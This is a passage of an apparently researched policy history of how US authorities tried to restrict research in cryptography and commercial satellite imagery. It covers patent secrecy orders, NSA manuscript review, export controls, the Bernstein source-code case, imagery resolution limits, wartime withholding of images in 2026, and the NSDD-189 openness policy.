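A 1951 law requires the Patent Office to keep an invention secret if a defence agency asks it to. The Patent Office issued the 1978 order against George Davida at the NSA's request. The order included no reason, end date or indication of how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. Davida's chancellor complained to the NSF, which had paid for the research, and newspapers publicised both cases. The Patent Office lifted Davida's order first and the engineers' in October. *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* (Landau, 1988) reports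 that the official explanation for Davida's order was a "bureaucratic snafu".

Boak said more frankly in his lectures that people who classify information are quite capable of claiming irreparable harm when there is little or none. His example was past insistence on patent secrecy for trivial devices.

Secrecy orders were also weak because they reached only people who applied for a patent. The Patent Office could not stop a mathematician who published a method without applying for one. An order could also come too late. In July 1986, Shamir and two colleagues in Israel, Uriel Feige and Amos Fiat, applied for an American patent on a way for a card with a chip to prove its owner's identity without revealing the secret that proves it. On 6 January 1987, three days before the deadline, the Patent Office imposed secrecy at the US Army's request and told them to warn every American who had learned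 of the work. But they had already lectured on it the previous summer in Israel, Europe and the United States.

The government soon withdrew the order, officially because the inventors were not Americans. Landau thinks the NSA quietly helped get it lifted, though the agency would not confirm this. If she is right, the NSA had decided within a decade that some secrecy in its own field did more harm than good.

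Still, most inventors apparently put up with secrecy orders. The Patent Office was issuing about 350 new ones a year in the 1980s, across all technologies, and received only about fifty petitions for relief. Davida and Shamir, however, had universities, colleagues and reporters on their side.

### The fight over grants

The federal government provided almost all the money for serious academic work on cryptography, so research grants looked like a more promising means of control. But most of that money came from agencies other than the NSA.

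Accounts differ on how hard the NSA pressed the NSF. Pierce writes that in 1975 the NSA tried to stop all NSF grants in the field by claiming that it alone could fund such work. Wallerstein says only that a grantee asked whether the NSA had this sole authority, and that the NSF's lawyers found no basis for it. The Senate committee concluded that the NSA had expressed concern about certain grants but had not applied pressure. From 1977 the NSF sent cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, but insisted that it would disregard any recommendation against funding that came without reasons.

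This gave the NSA a chance to stop RSA, which it missed. The agency reviewed and approved the application for the grant that paid for Rivest's part of the work. According to the NSA's internal history, which Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, the application's wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". A reviewer of proposals has to recognise a dangerous result before anyone has found it, and even the applicants usually don't know what they will find.

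By 1980 the NSA was reading grant proposals to the National Science Foundation more carefully. It objected to one from Rivest and offered to fund Adleman's research itself. Adleman protested because he feared that NSA money would lead to classification. *The New York Times* ran the story on its front page on 27 August, as Landau recounts in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*. The dispute reached the White House, which decided that both agencies would fund cryptography.

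Adleman got his NSF grant with the review conditions attached. MIT refused the same conditions for Rivest. It argued that they conflicted with its policy and were unnecessary, because MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to outside experts for comment. The NSF agreed to different wording, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981, more than a year after the NSA objected. The delay set him back, but the research went ahead openly.

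Boak thought the NSA had failed to make more use of this public funding because the officials who administered the grants came mostly from universities and sympathised with academic freedom. He called the funding a "wedge" that the government had not yet driven in. The NSF wanted to fund good science that would be published, and the NSA had no authority to change that aim. The NSA had more success within the military, where Inman persuaded the Office of Naval Research, which had also supported RSA, to coordinate its future cryptography grants with the agency. Funders seldom have to explain rejections, so outsiders cannot tell how many projects this stopped.

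### Voluntary review

Inman first wanted a new law, and his staff drafted a bill that would have let a government board restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison for violators. But President Carter's administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's control over trade and research, and the bill made no progress. Inman then began to argue his case in public. He told academics that open publication was harming the NSA's work, asked for a dialogue, and warned that he might return to Congress if it failed.

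At his urging the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was needed. In 1981 they recommended a trial of voluntary review instead, in which nobody had to submit a paper or accept the verdict. An author who took part would send a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The NSA would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.

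Hellman voted for the plan, and only Davida voted against it. Davida thought it impossible to separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and he expected a voluntary scheme to become a step towards a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and challenged two. Wallerstein reports that the agency and the authors settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Pierce, however, says that researchers had all but ignored the review scheme. That is hard to reconcile with 46 reviews, since Wallerstein puts the field's output at fewer than 100 papers a year. Perhaps a few cooperative institutions, such as MIT, submitted most of the papers while other researchers did not take part. The National Research Council found in 1996 that the NSA had asked for only a few changes and that the scheme had done no lasting damage to research. Inman says it ran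 for about a decade and then "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied so fast.

The NSA's review of manuscripts had little effect, although it was designed as a gentler version of Breit's committee of 1940, which had worked well. Physicists in 1940 answered to fellow physicists while a war was spreading, whereas the reviewer in the 1980s was an intelligence agency that often could not explain its objections. Journals had also waited for Breit's answer, but the NSA had to read a manuscript while the journal's own referees were reading it, and it worried that a "blockbuster" might get past it. Hellman doubted that stopping the journals would help anyway, because he said researchers who could not publish would give a hundred talks.

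### How long Britain's head start lasted

Three employees of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret. This was an unintended test of how much lead time secrecy could have provided.

James Ellis was the first to think of encrypting messages without a shared key. According to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998), he took inspiration from a wartime engineer at Bell Telephone's laboratories, who had suggested that the person receiving a call could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver could subtract it because they knew what it was. Ellis realised that the recipient of a message might likewise remove the need for a shared key by taking part in the encryption. He showed that this was possible in principle, and Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson later found practical ways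 to do it.

| Discovery | At GCHQ | In public | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | About six and a half years |
| RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, August 1977 | Just under four years |
| A way for two strangers to agree on a key in public | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Two to three years |

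These figures come from a time when only a few dozen people outside government worked on the subject. The lead also shrank quickly once the general idea was public, since the MIT team needed only about a year to get from Diffie and Hellman's proposal to RSA. Even experts who already knew the answer misjudged how close their rivals were. *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article by Bomgardner from the NSA's history centre, describes a classified paper of July 1976 in which Ellis wrote that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their concept work. A month later they had found a way, and in October an NSA employee recorded in a memorandum that the method was no longer secret.

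The head start probably did Britain and America little good, because secrecy kept the discovery from the people with the most use for it. GCHQ had shared the idea with the NSA, but neither rushed to adopt it. Boak told his listeners in 1981 that nobody could prove factoring large numbers would remain hard, that the keys would have to be about a thousand bits long even for short messages, and that an impostor could publish a key under someone else's name. Academics and companies later overcame these problems or learned to live with them, largely because so many people were working on them openly.

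GCHQ stayed silent about its work long after the method had become public. Diffie heard rumours, tracked Ellis down in 1982 and asked him in a pub how he had come to invent the method. Ellis replied that Diffie had invented it. Ellis wrote a history of the work in 1987. Officials kept it internal, although they recognised that academics would be interested, according to the release note reproduced in *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973* (1997). GCHQ published the history in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the British claim to parallel invention.

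### From papers to products

By the mid-1980s the NSA had largely given up on controlling papers, and in 1985 a presidential directive made openness the rule for federally funded basic research. Products were easier to control because the government could find the companies that made them, and those companies had customers, had something to lose, and usually wanted to sell abroad.

The NSA had already influenced the product that mattered most, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM designed and the government adopted in 1977. DES used an ordinary shared key. The simplest way to break such a system is to try every possible key, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number to try. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the NSA wanted IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Inman later said that the aim was to protect people and companies against their competitors,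 but not against a country that made a dedicated effort to break the code. But the National Research Council notes that some of the NSA's other changes seem to have strengthened DES against a method of attack that few people then knew about.

By the mid-1990s, export rules treated most software with keys longer than 40 bits as a munition, and the State Department took the NSA's advice on licences. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997) describes how Microsoft and other firms pressed to sell their best security products overseas, while the NSA and the FBI argued against them. The limit also affected Americans, because many companies preferred to sell one version of a program everywhere.

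In 1993 the government proposed that telephones use a chip called Clipper, which would provide strong encryption but leave a copy of each key where officials with legal authority could get it. Nearly all the written comments opposed the proposal. The government adopted it anyway as a voluntary standard, but few private buyers wanted it.

Export control also depended on there being an exporter to stop. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let ordinary people encrypt their email with public-key methods. Someone posted it on the internet and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years on suspicion of exporting munitions, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The investigation frightened him and cost him money, but the government could not recall the copies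 already in circulation. Meanwhile, MIT's university press had printed the program's source code, the text programmers write, as a book. The export rules did not stop books, so a reader overseas could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

### Code as speech

The difference between a book and a disk became central to a constitutional argument. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method both as a paper and as source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995.

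Bernstein argued that source code is a language cryptographers use to explain exact ideas to one another, so requiring official permission to publish it is a prior restraint on speech. The government replied that code differs from other writing because a computer can run it, and that the rules regulated what the program did, not any ideas it might express.

Both descriptions are accurate, which made the case difficult. Source code, like a recipe, tells its reader how to do something, and a recipe is clearly speech. But a person has to understand a recipe to use it, whereas anyone with a computer can turn source code into a working product almost at once without understanding it.

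Bernstein could win without showing that the government could never restrict code, because American courts allow officials to license speech in advance only under strict conditions, including a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. The export rules set no firm deadline and gave applicants no route to court. Pierce had argued in 1984 that the rules lacked the safeguards that would make prepublication review of cryptography lawful. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed, by two votes to one.

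That victory is a weaker precedent than people often suppose. The appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing. A court in Washington had rejected a similar challenge in 1996, while another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. The Supreme Court never decided the question, and people now argue about whether the same reasoning covers AI model weights.

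The government relaxed the rules in two steps. The first came in November 1996, when President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to add a way for officials to recover the keys. Clinton's order also declared that exports might harm national security even where foreign firms already sold comparable products, and it exempted encryption from the usual test of foreign availability. The administration evidently knew that its controls would fail that test. Fifteen years earlier, *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography* (Walling, Parker and Wood, 1981), a study for the Commerce Department, had recommended controlling only products significantly better than what foreign firms sold.

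In January 2000 the government gave up most of its remaining export controls on encryption. After a single technical review, companies could sell mass-market encryption of any strength to nearly every country, and authors could post free source code online as long as they notified the government. The administration had announced the change four months after Bernstein won his appeal, but the ruling was only part of the reason. Software companies were also pressing for the change, and bills before Congress would have forced the administration to make it.

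### Did the controls buy time?

The controls did not stop the research, but they might have delayed its use, and a ten-year delay would be very useful to an eavesdropping agency.

Most of the delay in the first ten years or so seems to have had other causes. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreigners adopted the new methods much more slowly than he had expected, because "there was no demand" outside governments. Boak had noticed at the time that customers were not rushing to buy DES equipment, though companies had been free to sell it for several years. He thought customers saw less of a threat than the NSA did, and he also blamed the government for being slow to publish technical guidelines. The business seems to have been small. Pierce puts American exports of cryptographic devices at $800,000 in 1978 and $1.8 million in 1979. Export controls may have held these numbers down, but most banks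 and offices at home, which needed no licence, weren't buying either.

The case for a deliberate delay is much stronger in the 1990s. People had begun to shop and bank online, which created demand for encryption, and the export limit determined how strong that encryption was for many of them. Web browsers sold abroad used 40-bit keys. In August 1995 a French researcher broke the encryption on one browser session in eight days, using idle computers at his workplace and nearby universities. The NSA could presumably do it far faster. For about five years, the rules probably kept a great deal of foreign traffic readable that would otherwise have been secure. By 1998 even DES, which used 56-bit keys, was too weak. A civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

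What the NSA learned from that traffic is still secret, so outsiders can examine the policy's harms but not its benefits. Walling and colleagues faced the same problem in 1981 and studied only the harms. They predicted that restrictions would leave civilian systems exposed and hand some business to foreign competitors. In 2015, fifteen years after the policy ended, researchers found that attackers could force many websites and browsers to use the old export-strength encryption, which programmers had never removed, and could then break it.

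More than thirty years later, Corrigan-Gibbs asked Inman whether he would make the same decisions again. Inman said he would have been less concerned with protecting the NSA's ability to collect intelligence and more interested in how quickly the researchers could get their systems into use to protect American companies. He had in mind the theft of part of the designs for the F-35 fighter. By then he had also seen how little damage the published papers did in the 1980s. In 1977 he could not have known that there would be so little demand for the researchers' systems.

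## How did limits on satellite imagery change as foreign competitors caught up?

In September 1996 Congress made the limits on satellite images of Israel depend on whether foreign firms already sold comparable images. Two months later, President Clinton exempted encryption from the similar test it would usually have faced, but officials went on to add the imagery test to the licences of American imaging companies in general. Partly for this reason, the government relaxed its limits on imagery in steps as foreign satellites improved.

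Most of the limits concerned resolution, which engineers measure as ground sample distance, roughly the width of ground that one pixel covers. A smaller distance means a sharper picture. A typical car is 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide. At 2 metres, it fills about two pixels, although an analyst can still make out buildings, roads and large aircraft. At 0.5 metres, it fills about 32 pixels, enough to tell a car from a lorry. At 0.25 metres, it fills about 130 pixels and the windscreen begins to show, but a person standing beside it is still only a pixel or two. Halving the distance gives four times as many pixels, so a cut from 0.5 to 0.25 metres reveals more than a reader might expect.

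### From Landsat to licensed companies

In 1972 NASA launched the first Landsat satellite to survey crops and the environment. Each pixel in its images was about 80 metres across, and newer satellites reduced this to 30 metres from 1982. Governments ran civilian satellites of this kind until 1984, when the United States tried to commercialise Landsat (Thompson, 2007, *A Political History of U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing, 1984-2007*).

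The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite* (January 2002) describes how a private company, EOSAT, took over the Landsat satellites and was supposed to build two more with federal help. After a dispute over funding, it built only one, and the rocket carrying it failed in 1993. Meanwhile, the price of a Landsat image rose to around $4,000, more than many university researchers could pay. This limited access to the images, but for commercial rather than strategic reasons.

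Congress returned Landsat to the government in 1992. The government sold images from the next satellite, launched in 1999, for about $600 each, which covered its costs. In 2008 the US Geological Survey, which runs the archive, announced that it would put all of it online for free. The Survey had never sold more than about 25,000 images in a year, but users downloaded more than a million in the first year after the change. There was little military reason to object, because a whole fighter aircraft fits inside one 30-metre pixel and France had been selling sharper images since 1986.

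Washington decided to let American companies compete partly because those French satellites, called SPOT, had a resolution of 10 metres and found paying customers, and partly because it was worried about the aerospace industry after the Cold War. The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, which returned Landsat to government control, also set up Commerce Department licensing for private satellites. A presidential directive of March 1994 clarified that companies could launch satellites with a resolution of a metre or less, but that the government could interrupt their work.

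By the start of 2002, at least 11 licences had followed. One was for Ikonos, which launched in 1999 and took black-and-white pictures at a resolution of 0.82 metres. Foreign competitors were close behind. A joint American and Israeli venture launched a satellite with 1.8-metre resolution in December 2000, and India launched one with 1-metre resolution the next year.

Until 2014 the US government still barred American companies from selling optical images sharper than 0.5 metres to anyone but itself and customers it approved. The GeoEye-1 satellite, launched in 2008, could take 0.41-metre images, so its owner degraded them to 0.5 metres for everyone else. By 2012 a French company was also selling 0.5-metre images. In June 2014 the Commerce Department agreed to let DigitalGlobe, by then the leading American company, sell images as sharp as 0.25 metres. DigitalGlobe's next satellite, launched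 that August, could take 0.31-metre images.

Radar images had a much stricter limit. A radar satellite sends out radio pulses and builds a picture from the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. In 2002 American companies could not sell radar images finer than 5 metres. The Congressional Research Service warned that the limit might hurt them, because Canada was planning a satellite that would take sharper images.

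### The rule for images of Israel

The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, part of the defence authorisation act for 1997, bars American companies from selling images of Israel that are more detailed than those already on the market. In 1998 officials interpreted this as a resolution limit of 2 metres, which they kept after a review in 2018.

Regulators reached a different answer two years later, SpaceNews reported. The office that licenses American imaging satellites found 12 companies in 8 foreign countries with satellites capable of resolution finer than 2 metres, and another 13 countries with satellites for both civilian and military use that could do the same. To check whether such images were actually for sale, the staff asked 16 operators and resellers if they sold images of Israel. Five said they did. The staff obtained 12 free samples from sellers and found that the true resolution was within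 10 centimetres of what was advertised. The sharpest was 0.4 metres.

On 21 July 2020 the Commerce Department published its finding that foreign companies readily and consistently sold images of Israel at a resolution of 0.4 metres, which became the new limit (Office of Space Commerce, *New Limits on Satellite Imaging of Israel*). The department had found little evidence of sharper images for sale, but invited the public to submit such evidence.

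Satellites that could take images sharper than 2 metres had existed for almost twenty years by then. From 2014 an American company could sell a 0.25-metre image of Jordan but only a 2-metre one of neighbouring Israel. The limit lasted because officials considered whether an ordinary customer could buy sharper images of Israel, not just whether satellites could take them. An official explained that some of these foreign images had been very hard to find in the United States a few years earlier, and that resellers had since made them easier to get. A test of foreign availability therefore loosens a control only after foreign sellers have entered the market and the government has checked what they offer.

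### Licences that loosen when rivals catch up

In the same month, the Commerce Department began applying a similar test to every private American imaging satellite. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) sorts satellites into three tiers.

| Tier | Who else sells equivalent images? | What the company must accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone outside the American licensing system, such as a foreign company | The conditions in every licence, including the limit on images of Israel |
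| 2 | Only other American licensees | The same, plus orders to stop collecting or distributing images for a time |
| 3 | Nobody | The same as Tier 2, plus temporary conditions written for that satellite |

A company applying for a licence describes its satellite and can submit evidence that others sell the same kind of imagery. The Commerce Department assigns a tier within seven days of accepting a complete application, after consulting the Defense and State Departments as appropriate. Officials must judge whether a customer could substitute one product for the other, considering resolution, colour bands, how often the satellite passes overhead and any restrictions foreign governments place on their own companies.

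The tier can change later without the company applying for it. Suppose an American satellite is the only one that can take a certain kind of image, and a Finnish company then starts selling the equivalent. Once the Commerce Department decides that the two are substitutes, it writes to the American company, which then has to meet only the Tier 1 conditions. The Defense and State Departments can, however, dispute a tier assignment and appeal to more senior officials.

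The temporary conditions in Tier 3 also expire. They last up to a year, and the Commerce Department can extend them twice, for up to a year each time. After that, the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State must personally ask for more time. This reverses the Atomic Energy Act's default, under which information stayed secret until an official released it.

The first set of these conditions reached the three-year limit on 19 July 2023. The government removed 39 of them, according to Breaking Defense's *NOAA eases licensing restrictions on commercial remote sensing*. For some kinds of imaging, the area still off limits shrank to less than 1 per cent of the Earth's surface. The government also lifted all the temporary conditions on the main type of commercial radar. Umbra, an American radar company, could previously sell data finer than 0.25 metres only to the US government. It could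 now sell images at 0.16 metres, about thirty times finer than the limit in 2002.

This time, the Tier 3 conditions lapsed because the Defense Department did not make a compelling case for keeping them. Foreign competition was not the direct trigger, since a satellite is in Tier 3 when nobody else sells what it produces. However, a Commerce official told Breaking Defense that the process allowed the government to adapt to changing international competition.

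### Cutting off images in wartime

Limits on resolution apply everywhere and at all times. Governments have also held back images of particular places during a conflict, whatever the resolution.

The 1994 directive created the formal power to do this, known as shutter control, which the current rules call a limited-operations directive. The government had never used it as of January 2002. It applies only to Tiers 2 and 3, presumably because restricting an American company achieves little when a foreign one can supply the same imagery.

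The exclusive Ikonos contract that the Pentagon used instead in October 2001 ran for 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon's mapping agency renewed it for another 30 days in November and decided which pictures the public could see. Unlike an order, the purchase brought Space Imaging income, but it depended on the company having very few competitors. The Congressional Research Service doubted that the government could rely on such purchases every time, and predicted that both purchases and orders would become less effective as more foreign satellites went up.

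The government can also stop sharing images it has already bought. In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine and blocked Ukrainian users from a government system that distributes commercial images, mainly from the American company Maxar. It restored access within days, after Ukraine agreed to a proposed ceasefire at talks in Saudi Arabia. The purpose was evidently to pressure Ukraine, as nobody had suggested that the images were reaching Russia. Maxar's contracts with other customers continued. Ukraine could still get some images from European companies and governments, but it had come to rely on those that the American government paid for and could withhold.

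### The Middle East in 2026

Private companies withheld far more imagery during the American war with Iran. On 6 March 2026 Planet Labs, a Californian company whose customers normally receive images almost immediately, said it would delay new pictures of the Gulf states by 96 hours. AFP's *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026) noted that the delay did not cover Iran itself, and that the company did not say whether the US government had asked for it. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) reported that by 6 April Planet was withholding all its images of the Middle East from the public indefinitely, at the government's request.

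SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet was restoring its Middle East images in early July, but the fighting soon resumed. In November Planet was again restricting access at the government's request. Vantor, as Maxar's imagery business is now called, had already imposed similar restrictions and attributed them to its own policies.

Officials feared that Iran would use the pictures to aim at American forces. Thompson had described nearly the same fear in 2007, giving the example of Iran using a commercial image of an American base in Qatar to pick out the command buildings. But the restrictions also covered Gaza and Lebanon. They included areas where American forces are not officially stationed, according to a New York Times video summarised in Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). Earlier images had shown damage from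 American strikes on schools and homes in Iran, and more damage to American bases than the administration had admitted. The safety of American troops explains a delay over a Gulf air base better than it explains restrictions on Gaza, where such pictures help people assess harm to civilians (Euronews, *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról*, 2026).

The United States also asked the European Union to hold back images from Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme. Copernicus is more like a state-funded open model than any licensed company is, because European taxpayers pay for the satellites and anyone can download the images for free.

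Following a request on 26 May, the Council of the European Union adopted *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) on 13 July. The decision ordered a 24-hour delay for Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 satellite images of part of the Gulf of Oman. The Council reasoned that foreign states or armed groups might otherwise use the images to threaten the interests of Europe or its allies. Two weeks after publishing the decision, the EU declared it null and void.

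The delays began before the decision and covered a larger area. Noovo Info's *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026), an AFP report, describes an investigation by the journalists' group Bellingcat, which found that since March Copernicus had been publishing images of Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank more than 24 hours late. These images normally appeared within hours. Bellingcat also found delays over the Red Sea, the Gulf of Aden and the Gulf of Oman. Hunterbrook's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* had found images of the Red Sea missing for 24 to 48 hours at a time.

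On 5 November an EU spokesperson acknowledged "restrictive measures" but would not say where they applied, saying that such procedures stay confidential unless the Council decides otherwise. The July decision may have been withdrawn because it was published by mistake, but the Commission declined to comment. A programme whose purpose is open data had been quietly restricting some of it for months, and outsiders learned how much only by comparing the times of satellite passes with the times the images appeared.

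A delay harms openness less than a ban does. Geoawesome, a mapping website, points out that a 24-hour delay makes Copernicus less useful for following fast events but preserves its value for later analysis and documentation. For example, a researcher counting destroyed buildings can usually wait a day for images that an army hunting for a ship would need the same day.

### What the limits achieved and what they cost

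American companies have long argued that the limits mainly help their foreign rivals. The best evidence comes from May 2026, when SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* reported that European firms were gaining new business from energy traders, insurers, shipping companies and news organisations that needed pictures of the Strait of Hormuz. Some of those customers may not return to American companies, since one has shown that it can stop deliveries when they matter most.

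The evidence on resolution limits is less clear. Umbra's chief operating officer, Todd Master, told Breaking Defense that the radar cap had slowed the company's growth and forced it to separate images that were slightly too sharp from those it could sell. But in 2002 no company that owned a commercial imaging satellite was making a profit, and the Congressional Research Service gave other reasons for this: images were expensive, aircraft had about 90 per cent of the market, and foreign governments subsidised their own satellites. The possibility of shutter control may have put off some buyers, but the industry would probably have struggled anyway.

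The security agencies reply that some pictures are dangerous enough to justify losing sales. The Defense Department wanted the radar cap because very sharp images might reveal secrets about military bases to foreign governments. It also wanted limits on photographing other satellites, partly to protect secret spacecraft that might be disguised as debris. These concerns are reasonable, but an American limit addresses them only as long as nobody else can take the same pictures.

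Images also became more useful to attackers, which gave the United States more reason to limit them. In 2002 the Congressional Research Service considered the near-term danger modest because most countries in sensitive regions could not yet process the images well. It also expected that countries without satellites would not be able to get pictures within a day for several years. By 2026 Planet was delivering them almost at once. But over the same period foreign companies and governments launched many satellites of their own, which left the United States with less power to withhold images.

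The restrictions apparently did not entirely keep Iran from seeing American bases. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that *The Washington Post* found damage at 15 American military sites in the Gulf, with at least 228 structures or items of equipment hit. The reporters worked from 128 satellite images that Iranian state-affiliated media had published, and checked 109 of them against pictures from Copernicus. Some of the published images may have dated from before the April restrictions.

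The restrictions may still have helped in a narrower way, by limiting Iran's access to recent pictures. An old picture is enough to aim at a hangar, since it does not move, but an attacker needs a recent one to learn which aircraft are parked outside or whether yesterday's missile hit. If Iran had to wait longer for recent pictures, or depend on a foreign supplier that might refuse, American forces gained something. How much they gained depends on what Iran could get elsewhere, which outsiders cannot measure.

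NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reports that the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole commercial imaging industry, especially companies that regularly supply the government. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the Commerce Department's space office, objected that China could easily supply its own images of the same places.

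## Which strategically valuable research stayed open or was reopened?

The cases of fission, cryptography and satellite imagery, in which someone tried to restrict research, exaggerate how often states restrict research once it becomes valuable. Historians write about disputes, so they pay less attention to research that nobody tried to restrict, such as the free Landsat archive. Patent figures give a rough sense of how common restriction is. In the 1980s American inventors filed more than 100,000 applications a year, compared with about 350 new secrecy orders.

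The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because research that is closed perfectly stays unknown to the public, as GCHQ's work on public-key cryptography almost did until 1997, so nobody can say how often states close strategic research. In the four cases below, officials had a strategic reason for closure, but it either failed or did not last. The cases are not a random sample, but governments paid for the work in all of them, which was not true of early fission research or Ikonos.

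### The fight over university science

In the early 1980s, US officials believed that the Soviet Union was catching up militarily by collecting Western technology. Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared Soviet intelligence to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner" and said it exploited weaknesses such as academics' dislike of regulation. Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defence, complained that the Soviets gained more than they gave in scientific exchanges. Inman, by then at the CIA, argued for protecting some technical information.

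The Pentagon and the NSF sponsored a National Academies panel to examine these worries. Its 1982 report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, is usually called the Corson report after the panel's chairman, Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. The report noted that research had moved closer to military use, and that companies were paying for much of the work with both civilian and military uses. The government's usual controls, classification and contract conditions, did not cover that work.

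The Pentagon intervened at the San Diego optics meeting in August 1982, after the panel had finished deliberating. The National Academies added a footnote saying that more than 150 of the 626 papers were withdrawn, which is higher than Pierce's figure. Many speakers heard only days beforehand that they might be breaking export rules or their contracts, and officials came to the meeting to warn them in person. Most of the withdrawn papers came from government employees or Pentagon-funded projects, so the Pentagon's own funding officers could have objected much earlier.

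Corson's panel agreed that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, much of it useful for weapons. But it found that very little of this technology came from universities or open publication. It also doubted that Soviet engineers could quickly turn published science into weapons. The panel worried more about know-how, which a visitor picks up by working in a laboratory for months.

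Controls would also slow American research, because American engineers read the same papers and universities trained the people whom military laboratories hired. The panel therefore preferred "security by accomplishment", which meant staying ahead by doing better research, to security by secrecy. It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

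1. It is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
2. It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source of the information, or the other possible sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

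Fermi's 1940 graphite measurement might have met all four if Germany is substituted for the Soviet Union. Academic cryptography in 1982 would have failed the last one, because people were publishing on it in countries without comparable controls.

The panel thought a small amount of research would meet the four conditions without justifying classification. It would let the government exclude citizens of certain countries from projects in this "gray area," or see a manuscript when the publisher did and ask for changes within sixty days. The university would still decide whether to publish. The panel doubted that voluntary review by the NSA would work in other fields. Wallerstein pointed out that in those fields the government would find it much harder to judge how a single paper might affect national security.

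The argument continued for another three years. The Pentagon wanted the right to review some of the research it funded before publication. In 1984 the presidents of Stanford, MIT and Caltech warned that they would refuse contracts that let it block publication. The threat was serious because the Pentagon could not easily replace those universities.

President Reagan set federal policy on openness in fundamental research in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, these results should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should use classification if national security requires control. Agencies must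 consider classification before they award a grant and review their grants periodically afterwards.

The directive was more open than the panel's proposal because it left out the gray area. An official worried about an unclassified project had to get it classified or leave it alone, and most universities would not take classified work. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an editorial in *Physics Today*, welcomed the directive as a milestone that scientists had fought hard for.

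But NSDD-189 allows other restrictions where "applicable U.S. Statutes" provide for them, and export controls are based on statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. The directive is also a presidential policy, not a law, so any later president can replace it.

### NSDD-189 in 2025 and 2026

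No president has replaced it, but the Pentagon has repeatedly had to remind its staff to follow it. After the attacks of September 2001, researchers complained of growing restrictions on unclassified work. Aftergood (2008), in *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*, reports that an undersecretary of defence told the armed services in June 2008 not to impose them. His successor, Ashton Carter, issued nearly the same instruction in 2010. The Federation of American Scientists could not tell what had prompted the second instruction, but presumably some contract officers had kept imposing restrictions.

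According to COGR (2025), an association of research universities, the Pentagon reminded its managers again in August 2025 to presume that all the basic research it funds, and the applied research it funds on campus, is fundamental. It told them to avoid publication reviews and export-control conditions unless a law or regulation requires them.

American scientists remain largely free to publish unclassified work, but newer restrictions limit whom they may work with. A House committee on competition with China counted roughly 1,400 Pentagon-funded papers between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged collaboration with Chinese organisations. More than 700 of them involved bodies linked to China's defence research. The Council on Governmental Relations (COGR) notes that others have questioned the committee's data.

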